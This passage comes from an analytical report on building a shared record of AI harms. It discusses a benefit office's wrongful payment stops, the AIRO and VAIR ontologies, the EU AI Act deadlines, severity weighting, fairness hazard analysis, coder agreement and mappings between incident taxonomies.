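| Paid again after an appeal | 245 | 245 |
| Still cut off at the end of the year | 2,205 | 2,205 |
| Weeks of payment lost during the year | 129,360 | 110,740 |

Earlier review halves the number of people who lose any money, but it reduces the lost weeks by only 14%. Most of those weeks belong to the 2,205 people whose cases neither the staff nor an appeal corrects, and for them earlier review only delays the stop by a month. The office would also make four more weeks of payments to each of the 1,600 fraudulent claimants it had flagged.

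The result depends much more on the share of errors that staff catch. If they caught 80% instead of 50%, 882 people would remain cut off, and the lost weeks would fall by about half even if staff reviewed cases only after payment had stopped. If staff still caught only 50%, 64% of the 2,450 claimants they did not clear would have to appeal and win to bring the number down to 882.

That share depends on the mechanism. Caseworkers who compare the two income forms might catch every error that comes from the tax confusion and none of the others. If they see only a score, or apply the same faulty rule as the software, as staff in Michigan did, they might catch hardly any. An office that knew the confusion caused half of its errors could also change one form, sparing 2,450 people a review.

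The assumption that all appeals succeed is generous. Staff have already reviewed these claimants without clearing them, and a tribunal that reads the same file may well agree. If only half the appeals succeeded, about 2,330 people would remain cut off.

### Ontologies that link the fields

In AIRO, a *risk source* can lead to a *risk*, which has a *consequence*, which has an *impact* on people or society. For the benefit office, the risk source would be the matching program's error, the consequence a stopped payment and the impact a claimant's missed rent. Golpayegani and colleagues separate consequence from impact because international risk management standards mostly address an organisation's own objectives, whereas the EU's AI Act addresses people's health, safety and rights.

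A *risk control* can apply at any point in this chain, so a regulator with a collection of such records could use a computer to find every system that has controls on its risk sources but none on its impacts. This search, which would not be possible on a set of news articles, would show where an organisation tries to prevent harm but has made no provision for repairing it.

VAIR describes systems in more detail than harms. It lists 118 purposes and 44 risk sources, but only four consequences, five impacts and 20 controls. AIAAIC's taxonomy lists 69 specific harms. An office using VAIR could record its system's purpose precisely but would have few terms for the system's effects on claimants.

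Golpayegani and colleagues tested their ontologies on an imaginary exam-monitoring tool and two real systems from the AIAAIC database. One of the real systems was VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. It calculates a score from answers to questions that could be ambiguous. Officers may raise the score, but an outside audit found that in most cases they trusted it despite warning signs. AIRO can represent this whole sequence, from the questionnaire to the lack of police protection.

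The trial shows that people who know the ontology well can describe three cases with it, but not that two people unfamiliar with it would describe VioGén the same way. Golpayegani and colleagues also ran software checks on both ontologies, but these detect contradictions and missing definitions, not disagreement between users.

Other researchers have reused AIRO more than VAIR. Golpayegani and colleagues examined 121 papers and theses that cite their earlier work, and found that 22 of the 63 that cite AIRO reuse the ontology, compared with 8 of the 58 that cite VAIR. IBM's research group is among the users. Both ontologies are now part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a larger set of terms that a World Wide Web Consortium group maintains, but only two studies have so far used AIRO through it.

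The AI Act could eventually give organisations a stronger reason to keep such records, since Golpayegani and colleagues designed AIRO around the Act's risk management and documentation duties for high-risk systems. Those duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to these systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The Act's bans on certain practices and its rules for general-purpose models already apply.

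A benefit office may have even longer to comply. Systems that judge whether people are eligible for essential public assistance are on the high-risk list. But a public authority that already has such a system in service before the new rules start has until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software. An office that installs its fraud model in 2026 could therefore run it for almost four years before it had to produce these documents.

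The detailed standards are late too. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards that will explain how to meet the high-risk duties, the one on quality management. Golpayegani and colleagues used international standards in place of the missing ones, so some of AIRO's definitions may have to change.

### Severity bands

A record of severity has to distinguish a late payment from an eviction. The simplest way is to sort harms into bands and give each band a weight. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, do this for bias in language models. They put medical, legal, recruitment and mental-health uses in a severe band with a weight of 3. Education, recommendation and translation count as moderate, with a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots as mild, with a weight of 1. Each model receives a fairness score between 0 and 1 on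 each of 12 datasets, and its overall score is

100 × (sum of weight × fairness score) / (sum of weights)

Mekky and colleagues report that the weights change the order of the eight models they tested considerably. GPT-4.1, for example, drops from second place to fourth. But the unweighted totals in their results are not the averages of the scores printed beside them:

| Model | Reported unweighted score | Average of its 12 scores | Weighted score |
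|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.6 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| o4-mini | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.8 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.3 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA 3B | 36.9 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| LLaMA 8B | 38.2 | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| LLaMA 1B | 22.9 | 42.5 | 43.3 |

With the true averages, the severity weights only swap second place with third and seventh with eighth. GPT-4.1 is fifth with or without the weights. The results therefore give little support to the claim that severity weights reorder the models.

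These bands would not suit a record of decisions about people, though the idea behind them could still be useful. Each band applies to a whole field of use, so every biased hiring result is rated severe. The nine fields do not include welfare or credit. The weights also treat three mild harms as equal to one severe harm, but few claimants would accept that three late fees are as bad as an eviction. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that their tiers and weights are value judgements and invite users to change them.

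Agarwal and Nene's severity levels have a different drawback. They are designed for telecoms and power networks, where "critical" means a nationwide outage and "low" means a brief slowdown. If a benefit office wrongly stopped 4,900 payments while its software ran perfectly, the error would rate "low" at most.

A better record would store the facts behind such judgements, including how much money each person lost, how long the loss lasted, and what cannot be restored. A regulator and a claimants' group could then apply their own weights to the same cases, and readers could see whether the two disagreed about the facts or the weights.

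### Fairness hazard analysis in two organisations

Incident records can be filled in only after something has gone wrong. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from safety engineering to fill in many of the same fields beforehand. Analysts draw a diagram of the whole process with the people who run it, then mark each step where unfair treatment could start. For each hazard, they describe the consequences and the next decision it could affect. They rate its impact on a five-level scale and its likelihood on a four-level scale, combine these into a risk level, and propose a mitigation.

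The analysts tried it on recruitment at an international machinery manufacturer and at a school of a Swiss university. They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the school, in both human and automated steps. For example, job descriptions might favour a candidate managers already had in mind, and tired reviewers might judge later applications differently. The school could use a language model to write interview questions, which might give an advantage to applicants who prepared with the same model.

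The staff's reactions show why a record should keep hazards and mitigations apart. A manager at the manufacturer called it "super realistic" that the layout of a CV could sway reviewers, but rejected a standard application form as a mitigation because it would feel like policing people at the first encounter. The school's staff rejected the analysts' wording of one hazard, that nobody was responsible for checking the whole process, and a manager explained that she was responsible for this for professorships.

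The two analysts worked separately before they compared notes, which gives a rare measure of how complete such a list is. At the manufacturer, one found nine hazards and the other 13, with seven in common. At the school they found nine and 11, with six in common. Biologists use overlaps of this kind to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping:

estimated total = (found by one × found by the other) / found by both

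The formula gives 9 × 13 / 7, or about 16.7 hazards, for the manufacturer and 9 × 11 / 6, or 16.5, for the school. The analysts together therefore probably missed about two hazards at the manufacturer and two or three at the school. The true number is likely to be higher, because the formula assumes that all hazards are equally easy to spot. The school's staff named one hazard that the analysts had missed, involving informal personnel arrangements outside the official process. An office that relied on one analyst could miss a third or more of its hazards.

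Broccia and colleagues did not test whether other analysts would give the same risk ratings, and say that this needs a separate study with more experts. The likelihood scale can also fail to show improvement, because its top level, "systemic", covers any hazard embedded in a process's rules. The benefit office's wrongful stops would be rated "systemic" at an error rate of 5%, and would keep that rating if the office reduced the rate to 1%. Recording exposure and the number of people harmed would show the improvement.

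The method is also much better at prevention than redress. None of the 29 mitigations gives a rejected applicant a way to challenge the decision. Part of the reason may be that Broccia and colleagues consulted three people from human resources and no applicants.

### Whether coders agree

A shared record is useful only if different people fill it in the same way, and few published schemes have figures on this. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest figures, from a classification of 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed children or could have. Two coders worked independently, and the researchers measured their agreement on a random sample of 150 incidents before any discussion. The table compares their results with those of other studies in this field.

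| Study | What people labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Harm category | α = 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Failure mode, meaning how the system went wrong | α = 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Whether harm was only a plausible worst case | κ = 0.58 |
| Broccia and colleagues | Hazards in two hiring processes | Both analysts found 7 of 15 and 6 of 14 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | How papers discuss the other field | κ = 0.48 and 0.38, between researchers and a language model |
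| Rismani and colleagues | Harm types for the first 100 measures | Two coders, no kappa published |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 300 texts about responses to incidents | Discussed until agreed, no kappa published |
| Wang and colleagues | Harms to disabled people | One coder, by choice |

These figures should not be ranked against each other, because the tasks and the number of categories differ. By the usual rule for Krippendorff's alpha, a value above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Both of Jiao and colleagues' alphas are in the lower range, and the one for failure modes is at the bottom of it.

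Coders agree more about the harm than about how it arose, probably because a news report usually describes what happened to the child, whereas the coder often has to infer the cause. In one example from Jiao and colleagues, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. They coded the harm as a loss of rights and freedoms, and the failure as an unreliable system. They also note that nobody had to confirm the alarm before police responded, and that the severity came from this procedure. Because they could record only one main failure per incident, their totals don't include the missing check.

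A mechanism field that allows several links would avoid that forced choice. The coder could enter the false alarm, the missing check and the armed response. Two coders would only have to decide whether the report shows each link, which is easier than deciding which link mattered most. They might still disagree about how far back to trace the chain of events.

The coders had most trouble telling a breach of social expectations from a breach of regulations, and improper use of a system from malicious use. The first pair accounts for 625 of the 1,331 incidents (47%), so any ranking of individual failure modes is unreliable. But the two categories in each pair belong to the same broader family, so confusing them doesn't affect Jiao and colleagues' main finding that failures of deployment and governance (779 incidents) far outnumber technical failures of the model (196). A shared scheme could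 use the same structure, with a few broad categories that coders can apply consistently and finer ones that they may leave blank.

A shared classification would also need a way to record that something is unknown. In 112 incidents, Jiao and colleagues could not assign a harm to the individual child because the reports gave too little detail. They did not code which company was responsible or who was harmed, so their data can't show whether the harmed children were using the system themselves.

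Language models could fill in such records much faster than people, but agreement between two models does not prove that their labels are right. Suppose two models sort 100 reports of wrongful refusals by cause. Half of the reports use the word "algorithm", and both models tend to label the software as the cause when the word appears. They agree on 96 reports, which gives a kappa of 0.92. But if the presence or absence of the word matches the true cause in only 60 reports, each model is wrong about roughly 40. Models trained on similar text may well share such tendencies, and two versions of the same model almost certainly will.

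High agreement between models shows that the labels are repeatable. To show that they are also correct, researchers would have to compare them with the conclusions of people who had read better evidence, such as the case files behind the news reports. Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement because it points to unclear definitions or reports that lack detail before any human coders are hired.

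No one appears to have tested a record with all 11 fields. A fair test would be to give complete case files to people who had no part in writing the definitions, such as an engineer, a welfare lawyer, a caseworker and a former claimant, and measure their agreement on each field separately. They would probably agree on the type of decision and the money lost, and disagree more about the mechanism and who was responsible.

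### What a shared scheme would make possible

Michigan and Australia made almost the same averaging mistake within a few years of each other. A database sorted by mechanism would list the two cases together, while one sorted by harm might put Michigan's under false accusations of fraud and Australia's under unlawful debts. Michigan had published its review by 2017, and the Australian scheme, Robodebt, continued until 2019.

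Australian officials had ignored warnings from their own tribunal, so another database entry might not have changed their minds. But it could have helped lawyers contesting individual debts by showing that another government had examined the method and overturned thousands of findings that relied on it.

A shared classification would also make systems easier to compare, because totals would no longer depend on how many harms each taxonomy counts in a single refusal. With common fields, a researcher could ask how many people each system harmed per 1,000 decisions, and how many of them got their money back.

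The answers would reveal gaps more reliably than counts of papers do. If 500 records of wrongful refusals listed a mitigation and only 20 of those mitigations were meant to act after the harm, that would be direct evidence that redress is neglected. This holds only if coders had looked for redress and written "none" or "unknown" where they found nothing, because a blank could mean either.

A shared classification may be most useful for matching mitigations to the mechanisms that cause harm. An office with a tax-form problem caused by conflicting records could look up how others had handled such conflicts. It would learn that asking people to check their data addresses the fault, while changing thresholds for different groups does not. The office would still need evidence that the mitigation had worked, and most of today's entries would have none.

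### What a shared scheme could damage

A shared classification could erase disagreements worth keeping. When a disabled person's claim is refused, she might see the refusal as an insult to her dignity, while an economist might see lost income and a lawyer a failure of due process. If the record allows only one of these descriptions, whoever designed it has already chosen among them.

Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, objects to fixed risk categories because companies adapt to them. A company can avoid a category's obligations by reorganising its decisions to fall outside it while doing much the same thing. He would rather map how the parts of a system affect one another. His argument is conceptual and draws on research into why students drop out of university, so it doesn't show how often companies do this. But any record that carries legal consequences faces this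 risk, and Green raised a similar objection to rules that cover only "solely" automated decisions.

This objection applies less to the mechanism field, because that field is a small map of the system. It applies more to the short lists of types and levels. The scheme's maintainers would therefore need to revise it regularly and keep the old versions, so that readers don't mistake a change of definition for a change in the world.

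Another danger is that nobody adopts the 11-field record, and it only adds to the many classifications that already exist. The AI Risk Repository found 74 documents that classify the risks of AI, and then added two taxonomies of its own. Agarwal and Nene also proposed their schema as a common standard.

The most serious objection to a shared classification concerns who decides what counts as harm. The AIAAIC database includes smog from gas turbines at a data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Agarwal and Nene argue that this is not an AI incident, because no AI application caused it. That is a reasonable way to limit one database, but if every database adopted it, none would record the harm to people who breathe the smog. With several competing schemes, a harm that one leaves out may still be recorded under another.

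Organisations would also supply much of the information about themselves. A benefit office might describe 4,900 wrongful stops as "processing delays" or give the cause as "incorrect information from claimants". The record should therefore show who made each entry and let claimants or their representatives add a conflicting one. Conflicting entries would make cases harder to count, but relying only on the office's descriptions would be worse.

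Most of these objections apply to fixed answers, not to common questions. Requiring every database to record who lost what, for how long and what happened next is less restrictive than requiring them all to use the same list of harms. The questions would still shape what people notice, but engineers, lawyers and claimants could give different answers to them.

### Mappings between existing schemes

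A more modest option is to keep the existing taxonomies and publish tables that translate between them. Of the 26 public fields in Agarwal and Nene's schema, the AIID covers seven and AIAAIC covers 18, but only five appear in both: an identifying number, a title, a date, the deployer and the developer. Even a perfect translation of these fields would let a researcher compare incidents by company and year, but not by what happened to the people affected. AIAAIC's detailed taxonomy of harms has since improved its own coverage, but not the AIID's.

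Translating the categories is harder than translating the fields. AIAAIC's "benefits or entitlements loss" resembles Shelby and colleagues' allocative harm, but their definition covers only people from historically marginalised groups. If 40 of 100 such AIAAIC records concerned people from these groups, labelling all 100 as allocative would misclassify 60. An allocative harm could be a lost benefit, a lost job or a refused loan, so translating in the other direction would require rereading each case.

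A good mapping would record whether two categories match exactly, whether they overlap, or whether one contains the other, and would keep the original label. SKOS, a standard for linking vocabularies, already provides terms for these relationships, and VAIR uses it. Some mappings have also been published. Golpayegani and colleagues mention one in which the auditing organisation Eticas links its list of AI risks to the AI Act and an international management standard. This mapping helps a company find out which rules apply to a risk, but it doesn't translate one database's harm categories into another's.

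Researchers who combine databases have mostly not relied on mappings. Jiao and colleagues and Allmendinger and colleagues each drew on the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor and reclassified the incidents under a single scheme. Reclassifying takes much longer than converting labels, which suggests the existing labels were not good enough for the purpose.

The number of mappings also grows quickly as taxonomies are added. Translating directly between every pair of ten taxonomies would take 45 tables, and nine of them would have to be revised whenever one taxonomy changed. Linking each taxonomy to a common list takes ten tables, but someone has to write that list and settle the same disagreements about categories.

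For harm types, mappings are still the better choice, because several developed lists exist and each suits its users. Mappings between them cannot supply information on exposure, the timing of a mitigation or the strength of evidence, because nobody collected it. Databases could add those fields without changing their harm categories. The benefit office could start by using its own files to record how many payments it restarted last year and how many weeks each claimant had waited.
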